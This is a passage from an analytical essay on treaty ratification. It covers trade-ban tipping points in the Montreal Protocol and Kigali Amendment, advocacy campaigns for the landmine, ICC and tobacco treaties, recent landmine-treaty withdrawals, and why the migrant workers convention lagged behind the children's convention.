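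Joining is better when 0.1 × *k* is greater than 5, which requires more than 50 parties. With 40 parties, the state would lose only 4 by staying out, so it would not join; with 60, it would lose 6, so it would. Each new party then increases the loss from staying out for the remaining states, and if all states are alike, they all eventually join.

If the treaty also pays the state 2 for joining, its result from joining improves to −3, and the tipping point falls to 30 parties. A payment to one state can therefore help attract others, because each state that joins increases the pressure on those still outside.

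Below the tipping point, existing parties do better by leaving, so a treaty with 20 parties could unravel even with the payment. If all states are alike, they could settle with everyone inside the treaty or everyone outside it, and either result would be stable. Economists call this a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) argue that linking trade to a problem such as climate change creates, at best, this kind of game.

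The example also leaves out a cost. A party to a trade ban loses its own trade with everyone still outside. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) on a 2016 version of Barrett's model include this loss, and it makes a large difference. If there are 193 states and each party also loses 0.1 for every outsider, the condition for joining becomes:

1 − 6 − 0.1 × (192 − *k*) > −0.1 × *k*

The tipping point rises from 50 parties to 121, and a payment of 2 lowers it only to 111. A trade ban with few members can hurt its members more than it hurts outsiders.

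The Montreal Protocol could avoid this trap because countries differ in size. The model treats all countries as the same size, but an exporter cares about the size of the markets it might lose. Once the United States and Western Europe had joined, an outsider risked losing its most valuable customers even though membership was still fairly small, and a country that joined gave up little by ending trade with those still outside. The largest early members also had reasons to join apart from trade. They were rich enough to worry about skin cancer decades ahead, and the United States had already banned most CFC aerosols in 1978.

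The entry-into-force threshold also protected states that ratified early. They were not bound until enough other consuming states had joined, so they did not risk making cuts almost alone.

These conditions may be hard to repeat. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warns that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy. Governments must be willing to carry out the threat even though it would hurt their own consumers and exporters. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban mostly covered chemicals that governments were already phasing out and a short list of products. Nearly everything a modern economy sells involves carbon emissions, so a similar ban in a climate treaty would cover far more trade.

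### Substitutes and the interests of producers

A simpler explanation is that CFCs turned out to be easy to replace. In the example above, a fall in the cost of complying from 6 to 4 has the same effect as a payment of 2. Membership figures alone therefore cannot show whether countries joined because of payments or because the chemicals became cheaper to give up.

The cost of replacing CFCs fell. Later case studies found that many American industries that used CFCs switched faster or more cheaply than expected, though they had argued in the 1980s that no affordable alternatives existed. Some saved money. Replacing CFCs in aerosols with hydrocarbon propellants saved American consumers an estimated $165 million a year.

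DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, announced in October 1986 that alternatives could be on the market in volume within five years, given appropriate incentives. The announcement came eleven months before governments adopted the Montreal Protocol and may help explain why rich countries agreed to it. Under international controls, companies like DuPont could expect a market for alternatives that cost more than CFCs. Inside Climate News describes certainty for the chemical companies as one of the protocol's positive incentives.

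Substitutes and producers' interests explain the behaviour of poorer countries less well. DuPont's announcement was public years before 1990, yet most developing countries did not join until funding was available. Few of them had chemical companies that could profit from the new products, and India mainly feared having to buy those products from abroad.

Large companies may still have influenced such countries in another way. Once multinationals had made clear they were abandoning CFCs, a country that stayed outside the treaty could expect to be left with outdated technology, even without trade restrictions. The OECD lists this risk among South Korea's reasons for joining, along with public concern, aid, technical cooperation and the grace period, and says that nobody can separate their contributions. It judges that the fund was critical for bringing in China and India and that, once they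 had joined, the trade restrictions gave practically every other country a reason to follow. That is plausible and fits the tipping argument, but it is an interpretation of a single case.

### The Kigali Amendment as a test

The protocol's later history is a better test, because its parties have amended it five times. Parties must ratify each amendment separately, and a party that has not ratified an amendment counts as a non-party for trade in the chemicals that amendment adds. The amendments share an institution and a fund, but their trade bans start at different times.

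The most recent is the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, which commits countries to reducing their use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These chemicals replaced earlier refrigerants and do not harm the ozone layer, but some warm the climate thousands of times more per tonne than carbon dioxide. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2019 with 65 parties. Its ban on trade with non-parties starts only in 2033.

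If the trade ban were the main reason for speed, states should have ratified the Kigali Amendment more slowly than earlier amendments, whose bans began within a few years of adoption. The table compares the amendments' ratification, using the OECD's 1997 totals and the dates in the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025).

| Amendment | Adopted | Trade ban with non-parties begins | Ratifications after about 5 years | Ratifications after about 7 years |
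|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 1990 | 1993 | Not available | 116 |
| Copenhagen | 1992 | 1995 | 72 | Not available |
| Kigali | 2016 | 2033 | 127 | 155 |

The Kigali Amendment was faster at both points, partly because more countries could ratify it. Only parties to the protocol can ratify an amendment, and there were 163 of them in 1997, compared with 198 now. The gap is smaller when measured as a share of parties, but after seven years 78 per cent had ratified Kigali, compared with 71 per cent for the London Amendment. The Copenhagen Amendment is a weaker comparison because its ban initially covered only a group of chemicals with no identified uses.

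The London Amendment also took a long time to be ratified by every party, until 2014, even though it came with both supposed causes of rapid ratification, a trade ban and the new fund. The penalty for not ratifying it was smaller than the penalty for staying out of the protocol, because the ban applied only to the added chemicals and the parties never drew up a list of products containing them.

A distant trade ban cannot easily explain why 87 states joined the Kigali Amendment within three years, though it can explain why states expect to join eventually. Even a generous estimate for the average global treaty is 27 ratifications in the same period. For most of these early parties, the cost must have been low, or the aid and other benefits enough to cover it. The first five to ratify were Mali, Micronesia, the Marshall Islands, Rwanda and Palau, none of which is a major producer of refrigerants.

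Several of the largest economies took much longer:

| Party | Ratified the Kigali Amendment | Time since adoption |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | September 2018 | Just under 2 years |
| Japan | December 2018 | 2 years 2 months |
| Russia | October 2020 | 4 years |
| China | June 2021 | 4 years 8 months |
| India | September 2021 | Just under 5 years |
| United States | October 2022 | 6 years |
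| South Korea | January 2023 | 6 years 3 months |

Five years is close to Mazzega's median for environmental treaties. An earlier trade ban might have led these countries to ratify sooner. South Korea joined the original protocol less than five years after its adoption, when its exports were at risk, but took more than six years to ratify the Kigali Amendment. However, one country's behaviour on two agreements three decades apart is weak evidence, and a trade ban would not have removed the United States' need for a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

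High compliance costs may also delay ratification. At the parties' 2025 meeting, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain and others stressed how hard it was for hot countries to give up HFCs, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The Gulf states were among the last to join. The United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Saudi Arabia all ratified between April 2024 and September 2025, and Qatar had still not done so by November 2026. A country that needs a lot of air conditioning has more to lose by joining, and no trade ban yet penalizes it for staying out.

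By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties (88.9 per cent) had ratified the amendment, the news site allAfrica reported in *Rwanda*. Participation was nearly universal after ten years. The Ozone Secretariat had hoped that all the parties would ratify by that month's meeting in Kigali. Several of the 22 that had not, including Sudan, Yemen, Libya, Myanmar and Ukraine, were at war or had barely functioning governments. Larger payments would probably do little to speed up ratification in these countries, where the obstacle may be that nobody has time to deal with the amendment.

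The payments may also be shrinking. In 2023 the parties agreed on almost $1 billion for the fund, its largest three-year budget. For 2027–2029 they agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money. Their technical experts had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica, so the agreed sum covers about 41 to 57 per cent of the need. Most of these countries have already ratified, so the cut will affect how well they can comply more than whether they join. Governments considering a future treaty may still remember it, because a promise of aid is worth less if donors can reduce it after countries have joined.

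### Rewards for ratifying human rights treaties

Many scholars assumed that states are also rewarded for joining treaties that contain no fund. A poor government might ratify a human rights convention, for example, in the hope that donors would send more aid or investors would trust it more. Such rewards would help explain why repressive governments sign up to rules they do not intend to follow.

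In *Rewards for Ratification* (2015), Richard Nielsen and Beth Simmons tested whether states that ratified four prominent human rights treaties then received more foreign aid, concluded more economic agreements with other countries, or at least attracted more public praise. They found almost no evidence of any of these rewards.

Some governments may still have ratified for money. They may have expected rewards that never came, and a few private bargains could disappear in an average across many countries. Donors might also have paid in advance, in which case looking for an increase after ratification would miss the payments. But the finding makes it hard to believe that general goodwill from rich countries accounts for the wide membership of human rights treaties.

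The contrast with the Multilateral Fund is probably due to what donors get in return. A tonne of CFCs released in India damages the ozone layer over Europe as much as a tonne released in France, so European governments gained directly when India joined and had a reason to pay for it. They gain much less when a distant government ratifies a convention against torture, especially if that government then changes nothing. The ozone payments also came through a formal agreement, with a budget and rules about who qualified, while states that ratified human rights treaties had no formal promise of payment.

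Payments are not necessary for fast ratification. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was ratified quickly with neither a fund to cover its members' costs nor a trade penalty for outsiders.

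## Advocacy coalitions and the money behind them

The landmine treaty also gained members quickly without a trade penalty for outsiders or a guaranteed payment for those who joined. Its supporters usually credit the campaign behind it. An advocacy coalition is an organised alliance of campaign groups, officials and friendly governments that works to get a treaty ratified. Its members need not gain anything from ratification themselves. This distinguishes it from a constituency, which is a group inside a state that expects to gain or lose from ratification and can make its government take notice. DuPont, for example, belonged to a constituency for the Montreal Protocol because it stood to sell substitutes for CFCs.

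A coalition also differs from a network of experts, such as the chemists who studied the ozone layer, because it has already chosen a remedy and wants governments to adopt it. Experts can tell governments what is going wrong and which remedies might work without taking a position on a treaty.

The same people can play several of these roles. Williams (1999) writes in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* that many charities joined the campaign because mines were disrupting their aid work, which also gave them facts that governments lacked. Jody Williams coordinated the campaign and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it.

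### How a ratification campaign works

Campaigns often begin before there is a treaty to ratify. Advocacy groups formed the Coalition for the International Criminal Court in 1995, three years before governments adopted the Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute. When the treaty opened for signature, the coalition already had members in many capitals. It worked first to bring the treaty into force and later to get every state to join.

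Much of a ratification campaign's work is clerical. Governments often ratify late because they lack the staff to process treaties, as Schachter and his co-authors found in 1971, and a campaign can do some of this work for them. The Court coalition distributed a manual that explained the Statute's provisions and how to ratify it. Campaigners may also offer a model law for a ministry to adapt instead of drafting its own. A handbook from one of the tobacco networks explained to ordinary citizens how to start a national campaign and win public support.

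Campaigners then concentrate on particular countries. The Court coalition sent "advocacy missions", which Oberdorster describes from an interview with one of its regional coordinators. For a set period, the coordinator worked with four or five national groups to get press coverage and make ratification a government priority. The coalition wrote separate papers for each country it targeted. With over 2,000 member organisations in more than fifty countries, it could usually rely on people who knew the local politics.

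Public tallies let campaigners show which governments are lagging. The first edition of Landmine Monitor, the landmine campaign's annual report, recorded that 17 of 40 African signatories had ratified by March 1999, compared with 19 of 33 in the Americas. It also named ten signatories that seemed unlikely to ratify soon, including Greece, Colombia, Lithuania and Poland.

International meetings give governments a deadline for ratifying, because a minister can announce a ratification there or may have to explain why there is none. Human Rights Watch (2011), a founding member of the landmine campaign, recalls a long series of meetings, some run by governments and others by campaign groups. Each ended with a list of tasks and who was responsible for each. Once the treaty had opened for signature, the campaign concentrated on securing the forty ratifications needed for entry into force, in a drive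 it called the "First Forty".

### Three campaigns and their results

The best-known examples are the campaigns for the landmine treaty, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which requires its parties to restrict tobacco advertising and regulate packaging. Each treaty needed only a set number of ratifications to take effect, so no single state could delay it.

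| Treaty | Opened for signature | Entry into force | Threshold | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | 3 Dec 1997 | 1 Mar 1999 | 40 states | 155 parties by November 2007 |
| International Criminal Court | 17 Jul 1998 | 1 Jul 2002 | 60 states | 87 parties by the end of 2002, then 5, 5 and 3 new ones a year |
| Tobacco control | 16 Jun 2003 | 27 Feb 2005 | 40 states | 44 ratifications in 2004, 66 in 2005 and 26 in 2006 |

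All three gained parties much faster than the average global treaty, which has 27 after three years by the highest estimate. The landmine treaty had 107 by September 2000, less than three years after it opened for signature, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2000). The tobacco treaty gained 110 in 2004 and 2005 alone.

The Court was much slower than the other two. The Rome Statute opened for signature in July 1998, not July 1999 as Oberdorster says, and one of her own footnotes dates the text to 1998. It therefore took almost four years to enter into force, not three. It reached 60 ratifications in April 2002, about 45 months after it opened. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which is generally not considered fast, opened for signature in January 1993 and took about as long to reach 65.

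Joining the Court also requires more of a state, which must accept that the Court can prosecute its citizens for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity if the Court judges that the state is unwilling or unable to do so itself. This requirement may explain the difference better than anything the campaigners did, since the Court coalition was at least as large as the others.

Landmine Monitor attributes the pace of the landmine ratifications mainly to the First Forty drive and the efforts of the Red Cross, UNICEF, Canada and Norway. The campaign publishes the report, so it is partly assessing its own work. Its contribution is also hard to isolate because Canada and Norway, as governments, can press other governments in ways that charities cannot.

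The way governments negotiated the landmine treaty probably helped too. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged the governments that favoured a ban to agree on one within about a year. Williams notes that they did not require consensus, so the United States could not weaken the text by withholding its agreement. Most of the states that wrote the treaty already wanted it, so they were quick to ratify.

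### Who paid and what the money bought

The known grants to the landmine campaign are small. MacArthur Foundation's *Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation* lists three: $120,000 over two years in 1993, $50,000 in 1996 and $100,000 over two years in 1997. They total $270,000, compared with $160 million for the first budget of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. Only the last grant extended beyond the treaty's opening for signature in December 1997, so most of the money came too early to pay for ratification work.

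MacArthur was only one of the donors. According to *A man and his billions* (2023), a profile of the financier George Soros, his foundation, the Open Society Institute, launched a Landmines Project in early 1997 that funded campaign activities on condition that other donors also contributed. Grant totals also exclude what countries such as Canada spent on their diplomats' salaries and travel, which may have been more than the cost of the campaign itself.

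Less financial detail is available for the other two campaigns. Oberdorster reports that the UN and private donors funded the Court coalition but gives no amounts, and she does not identify the funders of the tobacco networks. The published figures therefore cannot show whether more money produces more ratifications. Even complete accounts would be hard to interpret, because donors may prefer to fund campaigns that already look likely to succeed.

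It is clearer how campaigns spent their money. The landmine campaign had no central office or secretariat in its early years, and each member group paid for much of its own work. Williams recalls that faxes and telephone calls were a relatively large expense. Campaigners used faxes because people treated them as more urgent than letters. The campaign did not switch mostly to email until 1996, and it still dealt with governments largely in person, which required travel. Later, money also went to local groups. In 2011 ICBL-CMC, the joint organisation of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, invited national campaigns to apply for support (ICBL-CMC, 2011).

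Much of the campaign's labour was free or paid for from other budgets. A thousand charities that already care about a subject can use their own staff to lobby dozens of governments at little extra cost. A foundation could not easily buy the same lobbying for a treaty that few existing organisations cared about. The campaign for the migrant workers convention was well funded but attracted few ratifications.

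### Three features of successful campaigns

These campaigns clearly had the three features that Oberdorster identified. Each worked with an international organisation. The Court campaign partnered with the UN, the landmine campaign with the UN and the Red Cross, and the tobacco campaign with the World Health Organization, which had created the tobacco treaty. Each made a clear moral claim, such as that civilians should be protected from a weapon that cannot distinguish them from soldiers. Each also gave local groups information they could use to press their own governments.

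These features could plausibly help. An international organisation has offices and contacts in countries where a charity may have none. A simple moral claim is easy to repeat and hard to evade. Richard Price, a political scientist who studied the landmine campaign, pointed out that a complete ban leaves governments little room to argue over whether they are complying.

But Oberdorster chose these campaigns partly because their treaties had taken effect quickly, so her three detailed cases cannot show that slower campaigns lacked the same features. She counted almost twenty global ratification campaigns at the end of 2006, so slower ones were available for comparison. The migrant workers campaign, which she discusses only in her introduction, also had an international partner, because the International Labour Office was a member.

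Having an international partner probably explains little of the difference in how quickly treaties are ratified, because most global treaties have one. The UN or one of its agencies usually hosts the negotiations and then encourages states to join. The clarity of a moral claim is also hard to judge independently of the campaign's outcome. "Migrant workers have rights" is about as simple as "ban landmines", but someone who knew the first campaign had failed could easily decide its message was unclear.

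A better comparison is the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Its supporters made the same kind of argument about civilians, and their campaign had joined with the landmine campaign by 2011. The treaty had 110 parties after thirteen years (Karlas 2023, *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*). The landmine treaty had nearly that many in less than three years. Experienced campaigners with a similar message got much slower ratification, which suggests that the treaty itself or the security conditions of the time mattered a great deal.

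Campaigns can more plausibly claim credit for getting a treaty written at all. Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, argues that the landmine campaign changed what governments thought about mines through victims' stories, shocking statistics and celebrity support. As late as 1994, every state regarded landmines as legal. Belgium became the first to ban them in March 1995, and 122 states signed the treaty less than three years later. Rutherford also quotes a Canadian official who said that arms control negotiators had little else to do at the time, so the campaign also benefited from lucky timing.

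Rutherford concedes that strategic interests can explain which states signed and which did not, but he thinks they cannot explain why governments took up the subject. The record of mine producers gives his view some support against the objection that states signed because they no longer needed the mines. Landmine Monitor found that 17 of the 36 former producers that had signed by March 1999 had previously placed no restriction on production, not even a policy statement. Some of these may have stopped making mines anyway for lack of buyers, but signing made them declare an end to production.

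Karlas observes that all states heard roughly the same campaign, so it cannot easily explain why some joined and others did not. He argues that democracies and states in regions where many others have ratified are more likely to join treaties on inhumane weapons, while states in dangerous regions delay or stay out.

### The norm cascade

Neighbours might matter because governments dislike being among the few that haven't joined. In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a "norm cascade", in which a new standard of behaviour spreads slowly until a critical mass of states has adopted it, and the rest then adopt it mainly to protect their reputation. Price made a similar argument about landmines: once enough states supported the ban, leaders elsewhere would join to avoid looking like outliers.

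The mechanism resembles the tipping point in Barrett's argument about trade bans, with embarrassment in place of lost trade. It is weaker in that embarrassment works only on governments that care what others think, while a trade ban costs an outsider money regardless.

If landmine ratifications cascaded, their pace should have increased as membership grew. Figures from Landmine Monitor, Oberdorster, Williams and the Carnegie Endowment allow a rough check.

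| Date | Parties | New parties per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September 1998 | 40 | 4.3 (since opening) |
| 3 December 1998 | 57 | 6.6 |
| 31 March 1999 | 71 | 3.6 |
| September 1999 | 81 | 2.0 |
| September 2000 | 107 | 2.1 |
| November 2007 | 155 | 0.6 |

The pace of ratification increased after Burkina Faso deposited the fortieth ratification on 16 September 1998, but only for a few months. It then fell to about half its original level, when more than half of all states had still not joined. This looks more like willing states completing the ratification process than pressure mounting on unwilling ones.

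A defender of the theory can answer that the cascade happened earlier, when governments were deciding whether to support a ban. In December 1997, 122 states signed within two days, which fits that account. Signing is also easier than ratifying, so embarrassment should affect it more. But if the cascade mainly produces signatures, it explains less about how quickly states ratify.

### The United States, China and Russia

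The United States, China and Russia are a harder test because they have stayed outside both the landmine treaty and the Court. In 1998 all three seemed to feel some pressure over landmines. The United States said it would sign in 2006 if it could develop alternatives, Russia said it was willing to join in the foreseeable future, and China said it supported an eventual ban.

The United States, Russia and China stayed outside the mine ban treaty but changed some of their practices. By early 1999 the United States had destroyed 3.3 million mines and stopped exports, and Russia had stopped making the most common type, according to Landmine Monitor. China said that it no longer exported mines. Some of these steps came from an older treaty that restricts mines without banning them, and the American export moratorium dates from 1992, before the ban treaty existed. Even so, a country can apparently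 reduce its embarrassment at staying outside a treaty by following part of it without accepting its obligations.

For years the United States went fairly far in this direction. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that it used the banned mines only once after the treaty took effect, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than any other country for mine clearance. But in late 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send mines to Ukraine, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy allowing American forces to use them anywhere in the world. Russia, which like the United States was not bound by the treaty, has used mines extensively in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022.

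The absence of China, Russia and the United States from the landmine treaty was a large gap from the start. Landmine Monitor estimated in 1999 that the world's armies held more than 250 million antipersonnel mines, of which China had 110 million, Russia 60 to 70 million and the United States 11 million, together roughly 70 per cent of the total. The treaty could still do a lot of good without them, because eight of the twelve largest past producers and exporters had signed and stopped production. A treaty whose purpose depended on the largest powers could not have done as much without them.

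The United States stayed out of the Court and also tried to discourage others from joining. On 6 May 2002 the Bush administration announced it did not intend to join. Oberdorster argues that American opposition caused ratifications to collapse that year, and the coordinator she interviewed said governments always asked about the American position.

American pressure probably influenced some governments, but it does not fit the timing of the slowdown well. About twenty states joined the Court between April 2002, when it passed its threshold, and the end of the year, most of them after the announcement. Ratifications did not collapse until 2003. A simpler explanation is that few willing states were left. Oberdorster rejects this because fewer than half the UN's members had ratified when the pace slowed. But the Court's 87 parties were already about 45 per cent of the UN's members, and ratification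 of the landmine treaty slowed when it had fewer parties than that.

The tobacco treaty also fits her argument poorly. The campaign handbook she quotes describes "staunch US opposition" during the negotiations. The United States signed in 2004, which may have softened the effect of that opposition, but it has never ratified. The treaty still gained members faster than the Court.

### Withdrawals from the landmine treaty

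No state had left the landmine treaty before 2025. Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic states and Poland withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines* reports that on 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly announced that their countries would withdraw, citing the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland followed in April. The treaty requires six months' notice. The table takes the five countries' joining dates from *Legality and Reality* (2026), a brief by the Estonian defence institute ICDS, and their exit dates from the mine clearance charity MAG.

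| State | Joined | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 |

The five states that left were slow to commit, so their departure does not show that quick commitments fail to last. None was among the first forty parties, and Finland and Poland took more than fourteen years to join. In 1999, Landmine Monitor named Lithuania and Poland as signatories that might not ratify soon, and Estonia, Latvia and Finland had not signed. The five probably left for much the same reason they had hesitated to join. Their hesitation fits Karlas's argument that insecure states delay joining such treaties.

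If concern for their reputation helped bring the withdrawing states into the treaty, it was not strong enough to keep them there once the military threat grew. Four of them also announced their decision together, which must have made each less conspicuous. The final report of the parties' meeting in December 2025 expressed "regret". Abramson reports that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this was too weak.

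Ukraine, which ratified in 2005, is a more serious case because it is still a party. In July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a state at war cannot withdraw. Ukraine has since made and used new mines, including some it drops from drones, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

The treaty had 166 parties before the withdrawals and now has 162, including Lebanon, which joined in 2026. Some of its effects are also slow to reverse. Ninety-four countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines, so a state that leaves may have to build or buy a new stockpile. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028.

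Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict, after years of citing its security situation as a reason to stay out. Danger therefore does not always stop a state from joining. But Lebanon says it has never produced or exported mines, and the UN peacekeeping force there estimated in 2023 that contamination affected at least 200,000 people, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Its government had less use for new mines than Poland's did and more reason to want existing ones cleared.

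## Constituencies that want ratification

The Lebanese government could expect some gratitude at home for joining the landmine treaty, because so many people there live near mines. Most treaties have no such group of likely supporters. Whether a treaty has a constituency depends on who in the country gains from ratification, who loses, and whether either group can make the government act.

People can agree with a treaty's purpose without gaining from their own country's ratification. Those who would benefit if other countries joined have little reason to press their own government to ratify, unless its joining would bring in the others. A large group of supporters may also have little influence. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Ten companies that could each lose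 a tenth of their sales are more likely to hire lobbyists than a million people who could each save a dollar.

### Two human rights treaties

Governments spent more than ten years drafting the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which covers children's civil, political, economic, social and cultural rights. It opened for signature on 26 January 1990, and 61 states signed that day. It took effect on 2 September, thirty days after the twentieth ratification, according to the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* page. At least 170 states joined during the 1990s. The last two to join were Somalia and South Sudan, in 2015, according to Humanium's *Signatory States and Parties to the Convention*.

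The convention's 196 parties outnumber the UN's 193 members because they include the Holy See, the State of Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue. The United States is the only UN member that has not ratified it.

The migrant workers convention grew slowly, according to the dates in the United Nations Treaty Collection's *International Convention on the Protection of the Rights of All Migrant Workers*. Egypt was the first to ratify, 26 months after adoption. The convention had six parties after five years, about a third of the average for environmental treaties, and fifteen after ten years. It had 58 after Malawi joined in September 2022 and has about 60 now.

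Charities campaigned for both conventions, as Oberdorster points out, so the existence of a campaign cannot explain the gap in ratification. The most obvious explanations are UNICEF's support for the children's convention, a 1990 summit of world leaders, the burden on countries that receive migrants, and the freedom to opt out of particular obligations.

### UNICEF and the World Summit for Children

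UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, already had staff and programmes in most developing countries, so it could raise the children's convention with ministers it dealt with regularly. UNICEF may also have helped create constituencies inside governments, since health and education officials could cite the convention when asking for larger budgets.

On 29 and 30 September 1990, 71 heads of state and government met in New York for the World Summit for Children, which UNICEF had helped to organise. A leader who wanted something to announce there could ratify the Convention on the Rights of the Child with little difficulty.

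The dates limit how much the summit can explain. The 61 first-day signatures came eight months before the leaders met, and the twentieth ratification came about eight weeks before. Some governments may have hurried because they knew the summit was coming, but the summit more plausibly explains why ratifications kept arriving after the convention had taken effect. UNICEF's own influence is harder to date because the agency had promoted the convention before governments adopted it.

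Migration has had high-level meetings too, without the same result. In May 2026 governments held the second International Migration Review Forum, a UN meeting on migration policy. A month later the expert committee that monitors the migrant workers convention was still discussing how to advance its ratification campaign, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Protection of the Rights of All Migrant Workers* (2026). During the UN's regular reviews of their human rights records, more than two dozen states had accepted recommendations to ratify, and the committee urged them to do so. It also complained of chronic resource shortages.

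A summit probably speeds up ratification mainly when leaders already want to be seen supporting the treaty. The 71 leaders who travelled to New York in 1990 probably would not have gone there to promise more rights to foreign workers.

### The cost to countries that receive migrants

The children's convention mostly benefits a country's own children, whose parents can often vote. In most countries, no organised group expected to lose much from it.

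The migrant workers convention mostly benefits foreigners. It entitles migrant workers and their families, whatever their legal status, to the same treatment as nationals in certain areas, according to Migrant Forum in Asia's *Ratification campaign*. Employers and public services in the countries where migrants work would bear much of the cost, and the migrants usually cannot vote there.

Membership follows this pattern. In 2014 the monitoring committee regretted that no major developed destination country had ratified, and it named the United States, the members of the European Union and the Gulf countries, as UN News' *As ratifications lag, UN experts renew call for States to sign treaty* (2014) reported. None of them had joined by September 2022 either. The UN Committee on Migrant Workers reported in 2025 that 43 of the 46 members of the Council of Europe were not parties. (The UN's list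 suggests 42, because Albania, Azerbaijan, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Türkiye have all joined.)

All the European countries ratified the children's convention, so slow parliaments or a general dislike of UN treaties cannot explain why so few ratified the other one.

The committee disputes that the migrant workers convention is demanding, arguing that it creates no new rights and only spells out how existing standards apply to migrants. But destination countries may object to that detail even if they have already accepted the principle, because a detailed right is harder to interpret narrowly than a general one.

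Their reluctance explains only part of the gap. About 133 UN members have not joined, and about 99 remain after excluding the 27 members of the European Union, the six Gulf monarchies and the United States. A few of these, such as Canada and Australia, are also rich destinations, but most are not. Pakistan, Nepal and Viet Nam all send large numbers of workers abroad, and none was on the UN's list in 2022.

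Ratifying the convention does little for a country's own workers abroad, which helps explain why some countries of origin have not done so. A Nepali worker in Qatar would gain if Qatar ratified but would gain little if Nepal did. Nepal would also take on duties to protect migrants without changing how any other government treats Nepalis.

Mexico's record shows how weak the incentive was. Mexico was the first country to sign, in May 1991, and it helped pay for the ratification campaign. Yet it did not ratify until March 1999, more than eight years after adoption. Even then it attached a reservation protecting its constitutional power to expel foreigners, which it kept until 2014.

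### The use of reservations

When a state joins a treaty, it can make a reservation, which is a statement that excludes or changes some of the treaty's obligations for that state. Reservations made the children's convention easier to ratify. Britain joined in 1991 but reserved the right to apply its immigration laws, and it kept that reservation until 2008. Several other governments excluded any provision that conflicted with Islamic law.

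The migrant workers convention also permits reservations, so the freedom to make them cannot explain the difference. Nineteen of the 58 states on the UN's list attached a reservation or declaration. Many of these were minor, such as a refusal to submit disputes to arbitration, and a few accepted extra supervision. Others protected national policy. Türkiye kept its restrictions on foreigners buying property or forming trade unions, and Sri Lanka kept its visa rules for foreign workers.

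But reservations were less useful to destination countries reluctant to ratify the migrant workers convention. Immigration is a small part of the children's convention, so Britain could exclude it and still accept nearly everything else. The migrant workers convention is entirely about immigration, and it forbids states to exclude any category of migrant worker, such as those without legal status. A reservation broad enough to satisfy a reluctant government would have left very little to ratify.

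UNICEF and the summit probably made willing governments ratify sooner, perhaps by several years. They could do this because few governments faced domestic opposition. The migrant workers convention lacked a comparable push, but it also lacked people who stood to gain from ratification and could influence their governments. A better campaign might have persuaded more countries of origin to ratify, but it is much less likely to have persuaded the European Union or the Gulf states.

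### American opposition to the children's convention

The United States is the exception because the children's convention met organised opposition there. Human Rights Watch (2014) reports that opponents called it "anti-family" and argued that it would undermine parents' freedom to raise and discipline their children. The convention refers repeatedly to parents' rights and responsibilities, but the charge could mobilise people without being accurate. A committed minority can greatly reduce the chances of ratifying a treaty that needs two thirds of the Senate, especially when most supporters care more about other issues.

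The opponents' complaint was fairly specific. In 2002 the United States ratified two of the convention's optional protocols, separate treaties that have little to do with how parents discipline their children. One covers child soldiers, and the other covers the sale and sexual exploitation of children.

### The chemical weapons deadline

The Chemical Weapons Convention also had determined opponents in the Senate, but the U.S. chemical industry, one of the country's largest, supported it. The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The United States signed it in January 1993, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate that November.

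The convention would take effect 180 days after the sixty-fifth state ratified, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996). Hungary deposited the sixty-fifth ratification on 31 October 1996, which set the date at 29 April 1997. States that had not ratified then knew when the convention's rules for non-parties would start to apply to them.

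Those rules limited trade in chemicals that can be used to make weapons, which the convention sorts into three lists, or "schedules". The table combines the descriptions in the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* and FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law firm's 1997 advice to its clients.

| List | Chemicals | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons such as sarin, and ingredients with little or no commercial use | Banned from the start |
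| Schedule 2 | Ingredients with some commercial uses, for example in pesticides and inks | Allowed for three years with a certificate of how the buyer will use them, then banned from 29 April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities but that can also be used for weapons | Allowed with a certificate of how the buyer will use them |

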